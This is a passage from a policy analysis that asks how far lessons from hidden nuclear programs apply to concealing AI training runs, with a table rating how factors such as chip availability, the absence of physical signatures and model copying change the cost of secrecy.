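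The evidence on hiding best fits the view that only the method used to study nuclear programs carries over to AI. The nuclear cases show which burdens to look for and how to separate the effects of secrecy from other causes, but nuclear programs and AI training differ too much for the nuclear numbers to apply. The table shows how each difference changes the burden of hiding an AI training run, relative to what the nuclear record suggests.

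| Difference | Effect on the cost of hiding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The project must keep up with a moving frontier | Much higher, because delay is so damaging | Strong on recent growth, weaker on how long it will last |
| The project needs only a fixed level of ability | Lower every year | Strong on direction, weak on speed |
| Chips are common, lawful and useful for other work | Lower | Strong |
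| Chips quickly become outdated | Higher for long projects | Moderate |
| Training leaves no radiation or telltale particles | Lower, mainly because proof is harder | Strong on the physics, moderate on the effect |
| Very few companies can make the chips | Higher | Strong today, weak for the 2030s |
| The owner can copy a finished model | Lower, because the large site matters only until training ends | Strong on copying, untested for a hidden project |
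| Using the model may reveal it | Higher | Weak |
| Companies and a small pool of experts do the work | Higher, but falling as AI takes over research | Weak to moderate |
| No inspectorate exists | Lower | Strong today, but an agreement could change it |
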